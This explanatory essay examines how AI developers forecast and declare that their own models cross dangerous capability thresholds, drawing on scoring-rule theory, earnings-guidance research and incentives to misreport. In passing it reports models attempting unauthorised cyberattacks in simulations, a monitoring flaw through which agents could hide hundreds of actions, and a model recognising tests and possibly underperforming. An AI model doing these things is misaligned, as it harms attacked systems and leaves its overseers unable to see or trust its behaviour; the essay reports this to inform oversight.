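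Unreleased models leave a bigger gap in the evidence. On 24 November 2026, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* summarised an Axios investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models that surpassed every public system in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests. Some of these models might never be released. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside their laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, though neither had announced such a decision for its whole next generation.

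If companies increasingly keep their best models to themselves, a forecast about "our models" could turn out true or false depending on whether internal models count. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and described it as the first model at that level that it was deploying externally. That wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier, and if so, when. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting that the model was over the threshold "rather than dodging", but the announcement can only settle a forecast about released models.

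Internal models matter especially for automated AI research, because a model can speed up a company's research without any customer using it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy extended its risk reports to internal-only models, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite. This makes it harder for the company to leave its strongest model out of its public reporting. But months can pass between reports, so staff may use a new model for some time before the next full report covers it.

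### Changing what counts as a crossing

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a capability category under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would prioritise risks that met five criteria. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already present without the model), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and using its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

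The announcement did not explain which of the criteria persuasion had failed to meet. The reason may be that influence campaigns usually work slowly, which gives people time to respond. However, a model's persuasive ability does not depend on how the company classifies the risk. Because the framework no longer had a threshold for persuasion, an OpenAI model could become far more persuasive without crossing any threshold. If someone had forecast in March 2025 that a model would reach a high level of persuasion within two years, nobody could have used OpenAI's later determinations to check the forecast.

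Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mainly changed what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic cited the difficulty of building the higher-level safeguards on its own, a political climate hostile to regulation, and thresholds so ambiguous that no one might be able to show whether a model near one had crossed it. It considered defining the higher-level safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose and instead rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

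According to the personal post, Anthropic's leadership saw "a reasonable probability" that models would cross the higher thresholds for weapons and AI research within two years. The author saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. The author felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, but believed Anthropic had not made unreasonable calls.

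The author argued that staff would find it easier to report risks honestly under the new policy, because doing so would no longer trigger an excessive penalty. The post describes critics who worry that companies will do the wrong thing when it matters, and that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. The author partly accepted this concern, but replied that rigid promises in a fast-changing field can commit a company to measures that do little for safety, and can lead staff to follow the letter of a rule while missing its purpose.

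Both sides could be right. In the invented example, removing the penalty should raise the 0.75 chance that a company declares a crossing when the evidence supports one. But if a declaration no longer obliges the company to stop, it protects outsiders less. Forecasts made under the old and new policies therefore concern events with different consequences, even if the thresholds have similar names.

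Anthropic reworded the AI research threshold on 2 April 2026, about five weeks after version 3.0 took effect. The earlier text described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic said readers had noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. It specified the first meaning in version 3.1 and said that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance.

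A company could cross the threshold under the productivity reading but not under the one Anthropic chose. Suppose AI tools let every researcher write and analyse twice as many experiments, but the company has no extra chips to run them on. Its researchers might count as twice as productive while its models improve only slightly faster. Anthropic's clarification was useful because a forecast needs a clearly defined event, and Anthropic may have meant the stricter version all along. But Anthropic itself ruled out the reading under which it would probably have crossed the threshold sooner.

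OpenAI also announced changes to its rules while a model was close to a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plans on 18 August, before OpenAI had decided whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI could have redefined Critical to exclude Astra, but it presented the changes as a tightening of its standards, and two weeks later it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold under the existing definition.

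Companies need to be able to revise their thresholds. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mainly chat systems, and rules from that time would fit today's agents badly. A forecaster can reduce the problem that revisions create by naming a version of the policy, as in "the AI research threshold as worded in version 3.1". If the developer later changes the text, outsiders can still try to judge the forecast against the original wording, although the company may no longer publish the evidence they would need.

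### Where a developer's control ends

A developer can prevent its model from crossing a threshold more reliably than it can make the model cross one. In the invented example, cancelling the training run reduces the chance of a crossing to zero, but guaranteeing the run raises it only to 0.7, because the company still has to find out what the model can do.

A developer may be surprised by what its own models can do. OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical only the night before it told the public. The evaluations behind that conclusion also showed large advances in coding, a skill OpenAI wants to sell. A developer cannot easily train a model to find and fix software faults without also making it better at exploiting them. Altman said that OpenAI's models had advanced faster than the company expected, according to eWeek, which took the remark from another outlet's account of an interview.

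A company that pauses training delays its own crossing, but a rival may cross an equivalent threshold in the meantime. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* predicted that some developers close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. It also called it unlikely that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days are too short to disprove this. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and it proposed shared thresholds partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

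OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Predicting what OpenAI will do after a model crosses a threshold therefore depends partly on predicting what its rivals will do.

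Companies cannot keep all the evidence to themselves. The people who spoke to Axios disclosed the existence of stronger internal models before the companies had released them. Evidence also comes from work that other people do with unreleased models. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with a research version of Claude. According to Exame, the communities behind Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, and its library Mathlib reported that they had formally verified the proof. It gave outsiders some evidence of the ability of a system they could not test, though it does not show that the model had crossed any danger threshold.

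Outside testers can also reach different conclusions from the company's. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of simulated trials and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Both results may be correct, because the tests covered different situations. Without the institute's work, outsiders would have had only the comparison that was more favourable to Astra.

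Such checks depend on what a company lets outsiders see. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Even the US government learned of the delay to Astra because OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration", according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

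A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the developer does not fully control its own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and its results on some biology tests fell slightly. thezvi worried that the model might be deliberately underperforming. The lower scores don't establish this, since results can fall for ordinary reasons. But if a model did hide an ability, its developer could run every test on time, report the results honestly and still not detect that the model had crossed a threshold.

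## Why rewarding accuracy fails when the forecaster controls the event

People who want honest forecasts often score them and reward accuracy. This works well for weather forecasters, who cannot change the weather, but badly for a developer that can postpone a test or a training run. The developer can improve its score by changing the event as well as by forecasting it better. A forecast can also change the event because people react to it, and a forecaster may have reasons to skew it that are unrelated to the score.

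### The Brier score

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way of grading forecasts. The forecaster reports a probability, r, that an event will happen. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster's loss is the square of the difference between the outcome and r. Someone who reports 0.7 loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

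If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (r − p)² is the expected loss added by reporting a probability r that differs from the true probability p, and it is zero when r equals p. The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's uncertainty, and no choice of r can reduce it. When p is 0.6, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.24, while a report of 0.4 or 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.28.

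A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and developers use a version of it to train language models.

According to *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012), rules that reward accurate forecasts typically require that someone eventually learn whether the event happened and that the forecaster be unable to influence it. A forecast that a model will cross a capability threshold can violate both conditions. Because a crossing can go unnoticed, a grader would usually have to score forecasts of what the company will determine, instead of the crossing itself.

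### Pushing the event towards certainty

The unavoidable part of the loss, p(1 − p), is largest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. An honest forecaster therefore expects to lose 0.24 on an event with a probability of 0.6, but only 0.0475 on one with a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. A forecaster who can raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.95 before reporting it can expect a smaller loss by doing so. The reported number is still honest, so a check on honesty would not detect this.

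In the invented example of a company approaching a threshold, the chance of a declared crossing is 0.38 under the original plan, which gives an honest forecaster an expected loss of about 0.24. The company can improve the expected score by testing later, which lowers the chance to 0.24 and the expected loss to about 0.18, or by delaying training, which lowers the chance to 0.19 and the expected loss to about 0.15.

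The incentive to make a forecast come true matters most when doing so takes little effort and is hard to notice. A manager who has told the board that a model will not cross a threshold this year might well let a test be delayed from December to January, but no company would cancel an expensive training run to improve its Brier score.

Bacon and colleagues studied this problem in software teams, where a worker tells a manager how long a task is likely to take and then does the task. If the company rewards the manager for accuracy and the worker for beating the forecast, the two can gain by colluding. The manager forecasts more time than the task needs and the worker slows down to match it, so the forecast is accurate but the software is finished later than necessary.

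Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, considered more harmful versions of this problem. If a company runs an internal betting market on whether a product will be released successfully, an employee who has bet on failure has a reason to sabotage the product. A public market on terrorist attacks could in principle reward a terrorist.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

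A *performative* forecast changes the probability of the event it is about, even if the forecaster takes no further action. A prediction of high inflation, for example, may lead people to buy goods before prices rise, which pushes prices up. A developer's announcement that it will probably have an automated researcher within two years may attract staff and money that make this more likely.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this with a single number, α, for how strongly the forecast pulls the event towards itself. If the probability was p before the forecast and the forecaster reports r, the probability becomes

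αr + (1 − α)p

When α is 0, the forecast has no influence, and when α is 1, the event becomes exactly as likely as the forecaster said. Suppose p, the event's probability without the forecast's influence, is 0.6 and α is 0.5. If the forecaster reports 0.6, the probability stays at 0.6 and the expected loss is 0.24. If the forecaster reports 1, the probability rises to 0.8. The report is then off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the expected loss, but the event is more predictable, so the loss that even an accurate report would incur falls to 0.16. The total is 0.20, so the forecaster does better by reporting certainty, even though the event has a 20% chance of not happening.

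Weaker influence leads to smaller distortions. The table gives the report with the lowest expected Brier loss when the original probability is 0.6.

| Influence of the forecast (α) | Best report | Probability after that report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If the original probability is below one half, the forecaster instead gains by reporting a number that is too low. Chan also models extreme forecasts that make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because pollsters have called the victory certain. In that model, forecasters report numbers too close to one half. Someone correcting for the bias would therefore need to know how people respond to the forecast to tell which way to adjust it.

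In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a report a fixed point if it is still correct after the forecaster has made it, as 0.6 is in Chan's example. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which the only fixed point is not the report with the highest expected score, even when the forecast has limited influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world might respond to forecasts, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is one of the extremes.

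They also proved limits on the error. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the report's distance from one half. With an influence of 0.4 and a report of 0.8, the limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the gap in the third row of the table. The gap is therefore small when the forecast has little influence. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen responses to the forecast, the average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities. These were toy models, so the figure isn't an estimate of the error in any real forecast.

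For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the forecaster's best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. A payer might have to stake millions of dollars on accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half, and they prove that every rule this precise has a similar flaw. With three or more outcomes, such as a model crossing a threshold in 2027, in 2028 or later, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

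There may also be several fixed points. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct if published. The Brier score favours 10% and 90% equally over 60% because they leave less uncertainty, so it gives the newspaper no incentive to choose 10%, which would make a run least likely.

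Sometimes no correct forecast exists. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example. An event has an 80% chance if nobody intervenes and a 25% chance if the authorities do, and they intervene whenever the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 80% triggers the intervention and so is too high, while a forecast of 25% does not trigger it and so is too low. No other number works, because the true chance is always either 80% or 25%. Likewise, if a company always pauses training when its forecasters say a crossing is likely, the forecasters cannot publish a single probability that is both honest and correct.

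### Why conditional forecasts need careful grading

Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts can solve the problem of a forecast prompting an intervention that makes it wrong. For example, the forecaster gives the event an 80% chance without an intervention and a 25% chance with one, and both numbers stay correct whatever the authorities do. This requires that the forecast affect the event only through the intervention.

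A grader can check a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs, which gives the forecaster a way to manipulate the result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which also works with the Brier score. Suppose a company can afford only one of two safety measures, which have a 50% and a 25% chance of preventing an accident. An honest adviser would lead the company to choose the better measure and would expect a loss of 0.25. If the adviser instead claims that the better measure has only a 20% chance of working, the company chooses the other one. The false forecast is never graded because the company never tries the better measure, and the adviser's honest forecast for the other measure has an expected loss of only 0.1875.

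This problem disappears if the forecast cannot affect which condition occurs, which is another reason to tie a developer's conditional forecasts to choices it has already made. A decision-maker can also keep advisers honest by choosing at random among all the options, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to this when some of the options are bad enough. For example, a company should not run an unsafe training programme to test a forecast about it.

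### Stakes outside the score

So far the forecaster has cared only about the score. Now suppose that the event is fixed, but the forecaster benefits if other people believe that it is likely. Let k be the weight the forecaster gives to accuracy and b the benefit from each unit by which the report rises. The forecaster chooses r to maximise

br − k(r − p)²

The best report is

r = p + b/(2k)

If p is 0.6, k is 1 and b is 0.4, the best report is 0.8. Exaggerating by 0.2 lowers the accuracy reward by 0.04 but adds 0.08 in benefit from the higher forecast. If b is −0.4, because the forecaster gains when people think the event is unlikely, the best report is 0.4. If the formula gives a number outside the range from 0 to 1, the forecaster reports 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

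The bias doesn't depend on p, so a reader who knew b and k could subtract it. But outsiders rarely know either number, and for an AI developer even the sign of b is debatable. The formula is more useful for showing how the bias shrinks as accuracy matters more. Quadrupling k, for example, cuts the bias from 0.2 to 0.05. If nobody ever checks the forecast, k is close to zero and even a small benefit can push the report to an extreme.

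Forecasters often have a stake in a decision that their forecast triggers. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier gives the example of a company's strategy officer who asks a division head how likely a new product is to meet high demand. The strategy officer will pay for development if the probability reaches a threshold, and the division head may want the project for its own sake. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, accuracy has a weight of 1, and the project is worth 0.04 to the division head. If the true probability is 0.4, reporting 0.5 lowers the expected accuracy score by 0.01 and secures the project, so the division head exaggerates. If the true probability is 0.2, reporting 0.5 would lower the score by 0.09, so the division head reports honestly. Such a stake distorts forecasts mainly when the true probability is near the threshold, and it can leave other forecasts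 honest.

Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*. The strategy officer pays the division head for accuracy and deducts whatever the division head gains from the decision, which here is 0.04 if the project goes ahead. The division head then gains nothing by influencing the decision and does best by being honest. This works fully only if the strategy officer knows how much the division head would gain. If the strategy officer knows each possible gain only to within a margin, the division head may still benefit from lying, but by no more than twice that margin.

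The division head might also refuse to take part. If the deduction is larger than the payment for accuracy, an honest forecast would lose them money, so they will stay silent if they can. To guarantee a forecast, the payer may have to offer as much as the forecaster could gain from the most favourable decision. Boutilier therefore suggests asking experts who share the decision-maker's interests, have little at stake, or can be required to answer.

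### Paying forecasters not to interfere

Other repairs try to stop the forecaster from changing the event for the worse. Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it never rewards an action that harms the person paying for the forecasts. A simple version adds a bonus to the Brier score. Suppose the forecaster loses the usual (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, but receives 1 if the event does not happen. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still best. An honest forecaster now expects to receive

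(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)²

which falls steadily as the event becomes more likely. Raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.95 would reduce the expected payment from 0.16 to almost nothing.

This protection becomes expensive when there are many forecasters, because each person who could interfere needs a separate reason not to. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the cost relative to an ordinary scheme grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

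Bacon and colleagues use a similar idea for their software teams. Their rules reward accurate forecasts but lower the score for each additional day the task takes, steeply enough that a team never gains by waiting for the forecast date. The team still scores best by forecasting honestly, and now also by finishing as soon as it can.

Neither idea transfers easily to capability thresholds, because it's hard to say which outcome the public should reward. A bonus for every year without a declared crossing would encourage a developer to build more cautiously, but also to test less. A bonus for early declarations would encourage thorough testing, but also encourage the developer to build dangerous models sooner.

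*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results. If the payer rewards only accuracy, the expert may recommend a bad action with a predictable outcome over a good one with an uncertain outcome. The paper shows that the payer can avoid this by giving or selling the expert shares in the project, so that the expert profits when the payer does. But the payer can then reliably learn only the expected value of the recommended action. If the payer also strictly rewards honesty about particular outcomes, the expert may again prefer actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a partial solution: if the payer knows the smallest difference in value between the options, it can add an accuracy bonus too small to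 make a worse option attractive.

Boeken and colleagues also propose removing p(1 − p) from the loss and grading only the forecaster's error, (r − p)². This would remove the reward for pushing an event towards certainty. But the grader would need to estimate the true probability, p, from repeated outcomes, at least two for each action taken, and a developer crosses a particular threshold for the first time only once.

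Chan suggests paying the forecaster a fixed amount and imposing a penalty if an audit finds a false report. The forecaster then has no score to improve and can only lose by misreporting. Adding audits to an ordinary scoring rule reduces misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. In the example with p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, suppose an audit catches a false report with probability (r − p)² and the penalty is 1. The best report falls from 1 to 0.65, and larger penalties bring it closer to 0.6, but it never reaches 0.6. With fixed pay, the best report is exactly 0.6. The scheme assumes that auditors are more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from the truth, but Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look just as plausible as a true one.

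Hudson's solution is to have forecasters compete. Each receives their own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the difference between their expected losses is

(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²

The unavoidable loss, p(1 − p), cancels out because both forecasters face the same event. If one steers the decision-maker towards a more predictable option, the other's score improves by the same amount. Hudson proved that, with suitable rules for choosing an action, the decision-maker takes the best one in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no forecaster could do better by changing only their own report. In a simulated setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, AI models trained this way predicted more accurately across all actions, and the decision-maker did better than with models trained only for their own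 accuracy. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, but the method still worked in simulations that gave them slightly different predictions.

### Forecasters whom nobody pays

Most of these schemes need someone to pay the forecaster. Nobody pays OpenAI or Anthropic to forecast when their own models will cross dangerous capability thresholds, and a payment for accuracy would have to be enormous to matter to companies this valuable. A government could require forecasts by law, but it would still struggle to measure a company's stake in the outcome well enough to write a compensation rule.

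Audits seem the most practical of the repairs because they require only a penalty for misreporting, not a reward for accuracy. An auditor could compare a company's published forecast with its internal ones, even without being able to observe the true probability of a crossing. If the company tells the public that a crossing within a year is unlikely while basing its own plans on a 70% chance, the difference is evidence of misreporting whatever happens later. Chan makes a similar point about financial institutions, whose documents investigators can obtain by subpoena. External reviewers of the kind Anthropic's policy provides for could do these audits if the company let them see its internal forecasts. Audits would not catch a company that wrote down no internal forecast, or one whose staff had come to believe the forecast that suited the company.

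Competitive scoring is also possible without payment. Anyone could publish a developer's Brier loss beside that of outside forecasters who answered the same questions, and the comparison would give the developer no credit for choosing easy events. But Hudson's assumption of shared knowledge fails badly here. Suppose outsiders put the chance of a declared crossing at 0.38. The developer then postpones its tests without telling them, which lowers the chance to 0.24, and forecasts 0.24. Its expected Brier loss is now about 0.02 lower than theirs, so scoring against outsiders would reward the company for keeping its plans secret. The comparison is fairer if the developer publishes its training and testing schedule before anyone forecasts, and if outsiders can revise their forecasts when the schedule changes.

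A developer could apply Chan's idea internally, since it pays its own staff. It could pay the employees who forecast crossings a fixed salary and give them no say over when tests take place. It could also stop the managers who schedule tests from earning bonuses for meeting a forecast. This would make the internal forecasts more trustworthy, although executives would still decide which ones to publish.

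### What happens with company profits

Company earnings guidance offers evidence from a setting where forecasters have long had this kind of control. Many listed companies forecast their own profits for the coming quarter or year. Their managers run the business and make accounting judgements that affect the reported profit. Suppose a company has forecast a profit of $100 million and is heading for $97 million. Its managers could cut $3 million from their estimate of how much customers owe but will never pay, which would raise the reported profit to match the forecast without bringing in any more money.

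Ron Kasznik (1999), in *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management*, tested whether managers adjust reported profits to meet their own forecasts. He estimated how large each company's accounting adjustments should have been, based on factors such as its sales, equipment and cash flow, and treated the remainder as a sign of managers' discretion. Companies whose profits would otherwise have fallen short of their forecasts tended to make adjustments that raised reported profits. He found little sign that companies on course to exceed their forecasts adjusted profits downwards. One likely reason is that investors are more likely to sue when profits fall short of a forecast than when they exceed it.

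The method is indirect, and a statistical model of normal accounting can misclassify an unusual business as a manipulated one. But the result fits the theory. The managers had made a public forecast, missing it would have hurt them, and they had an easy way to close the gap. An outsider who judged them only by how close reported profits came to the forecasts would have overestimated their forecasting skill.

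In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken (2005) examined how managers' forecasts are biased by incentives such as the threat of lawsuits, trading in their own company's shares, financial distress and the wish to discourage competitors. A company in distress may want to look healthier than it is, while one in a comfortable market may prefer to look less profitable so that rivals stay away. Rogers and Stocken found that forecasts followed these incentives more closely when a company's profits were hard to predict and investors therefore had more trouble recognising a misleading forecast. In the bias formula, k was smaller for these companies. Share prices reacted as though investors allowed for predictable bias in forecasts of good news, but not in forecasts of bad news.

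AI developers probably face less accountability for their threshold forecasts than companies do for their earnings forecasts. A profit forecast gives a figure and a period, and the company must report a result that outside accountants examine at least once a year. Investors can then compare the forecast with the result and adjust for the manager's record when reading later forecasts. Developers' forecasts are usually too vague for such a comparison, and developers decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold.

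## Reasons to understate and reasons to overstate

Whether a developer gains by predicting an early or a late crossing depends on who hears the prediction. A prediction that a powerful model is months away may please an investor and alarm a regulator. Both can read the same blog post, so the company can't easily tell each what they want to hear.

In the table, an early forecast means the developer predicts a dangerous capability soon, while a late one means it predicts the capability is years away or denies that a current model has it. Public evidence about these incentives mostly concerns investors and regulators. The entries for recruits, courts and safety staff are inferences from what each group can give a developer or take from it.

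| Audience | Forecast that usually pays | Why | When the opposite pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Early | They pay for the profits they expect from future models | A crossing could delay a release or bring lawsuits |
| Customers | Early for useful abilities, late for dangerous ones | They want a supplier that will stay ahead, but dislike the refusals and access checks that come with a dangerous model | Some customers, such as security teams, want the dangerous ability itself |
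| Regulators | Late | They may restrict a model they think is dangerous | The developer wants rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can |
| Recruits | Early | Many researchers want to work where they expect the biggest advances | Some candidates refuse to help build something they think will soon be dangerous |
| Rivals | Late | An early forecast may prompt them to spend more and move faster | The developer wants them to join a slowdown, or to give up |
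| Courts | Late | If a model harms someone, an early forecast is evidence that the developer foresaw the danger | A plaintiff accuses the developer of hiding a danger it knew about |
| The developer's own safety staff | Early | They are more likely to trust leaders who take the danger seriously, and they need time to prepare | Leaders want to avoid demands for a delay |

Whether a developer has more reason to understate or to overstate depends on its situation. A developer about to sell shares cares more than usual about investors, and one whose newest model might face restrictions cares more about regulators.

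### Why a developer might understate

A developer bears most of the burden of declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, while other people get most of the benefit. The safeguards that follow take computing power and staff time, and they may delay a release. A declaration also draws attention from governments, which can seriously harm a developer. TechCentral.ie reported an American ban on Anthropic's most advanced models, and a company that fears a similar ban has a reason to understate its next model's capabilities. If a model later hurts someone, the declaration would also help the victim's lawyers show that the company knew about the danger.

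The temptation is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous and outsiders are unlikely to find out more. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring a crossing would cost it $300 million in delays and safeguards. If it says nothing and the model has in fact crossed, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover this, which would cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business. These numbers are invented. The expected cost of silence is

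0.6 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $120 million

A company that counted only its own costs would therefore keep quiet, even though it thinks a crossing is more likely than not. If outsiders had a 60% chance of finding out, keeping quiet would cost it $360 million on average, and declaring would be cheaper.

Staff can understate a model's dangerous capabilities without lying, by asking for one more test or by assuming the model is below the threshold when a result is unclear. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's policy described feeling pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities.

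Small errors can also favor the developer. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The miscount may well have been innocent, but it made the company's case look slightly stronger than it was. Even without the error, METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to be good evidence about the risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

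In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Developers sometimes give early warnings about their own thresholds. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which reported that the model had passed Google's early warning alert for cyberattacks. Google found it "possible" that a revision in the next few months would reach the critical level, and had already sped up its work on safeguards. Google made this forecast despite having reasons to keep quiet, but the forecast committed it to less than a determination that the model had reached the critical level would have.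 It had to make preparations, but did not have to accept the full consequences of a crossing.

### Why a developer might overstate

Investors value an AI company largely for what its future models might earn. Suppose an investor thinks a company is worth $200 billion if AI remains a useful tool and $2 trillion if the company succeeds in automating research. If the investor puts the chance of success at 10%, the company's valuation is $380 billion. If a confident forecast raises that estimate to 20%, the valuation rises by $180 billion to $560 billion, years before anyone can check the forecast.

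OpenAI and Anthropic both had a financial reason to overstate in June 2026. Early that month, they announced that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public, and they were also warning about AI systems that might design their own successors. Daily Sabah noted that each company needs enormous investment to keep up with the other. The timing is consistent with a sales strategy, but also with the companies reporting what they saw, because rapid progress is a reason both to raise money and to worry.

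An early forecast can also help a company hire, since a researcher may prefer the employer that expects to automate research first.

A warning about danger can promote a product, because a model that could break into a bank must also be good at programming. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report about a cyberattack by what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which Claude had done most of the work with almost no human oversight. An information security consultant quoted in The Stack complained that Anthropic had dwelt on what its AI could do for intruders without giving defenders a single indicator of compromise, a technical trace they could look for in their own systems. He called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". His complaint suggests judging any developer's warning partly by whether it gives people anything they can use to protect themselves.

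Overstating is also fairly safe when a forecast has no probability or date, because accuracy then has almost no weight in the bias formula.

### The charge of fear-mongering

The best-known version of this accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI. In October 2025, he replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company gets its industry's rules to serve its own interests. He said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

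His argument depends on the fact that many compliance costs are the same for large and small companies. If a law requires a $20 million safety audit, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, while a startup may have to close. An established developer could therefore gain from a law that costs it money if the law hurts its rivals more.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the government. Fortune (2026) reports that on a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called the prediction "hubristic". Baker's account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

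LeCun has made a similar accusation in defending open models, which anyone can download and modify. After the cyberattack report, the US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". According to The Decoder, LeCun thought that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris he accused such companies of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He also compared them to the authorities who resisted the printing press.

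In remarks quoted by Futurism, LeCun also objected to treating AI as a natural phenomenon beyond anyone's control, since particular people decide what to build. His objection applies to capability forecasts regardless of who is right about regulation. A developer that presents a coming dangerous capability as something outside its control leaves out its own part in creating it.

Sacks and LeCun think the developers exaggerate the danger, but Gary Marcus's charge of "pre-IPO marketing" was about the companies' proposals to slow down. He saw these as an attempt to soothe a public that had turned against AI. In the same Daily Sabah article, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, raised an objection that applies even if the developers' forecasts are accurate. She argued that the real danger lies in harms that are already happening, such as job losses, surveillance and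 growing concentrations of power.

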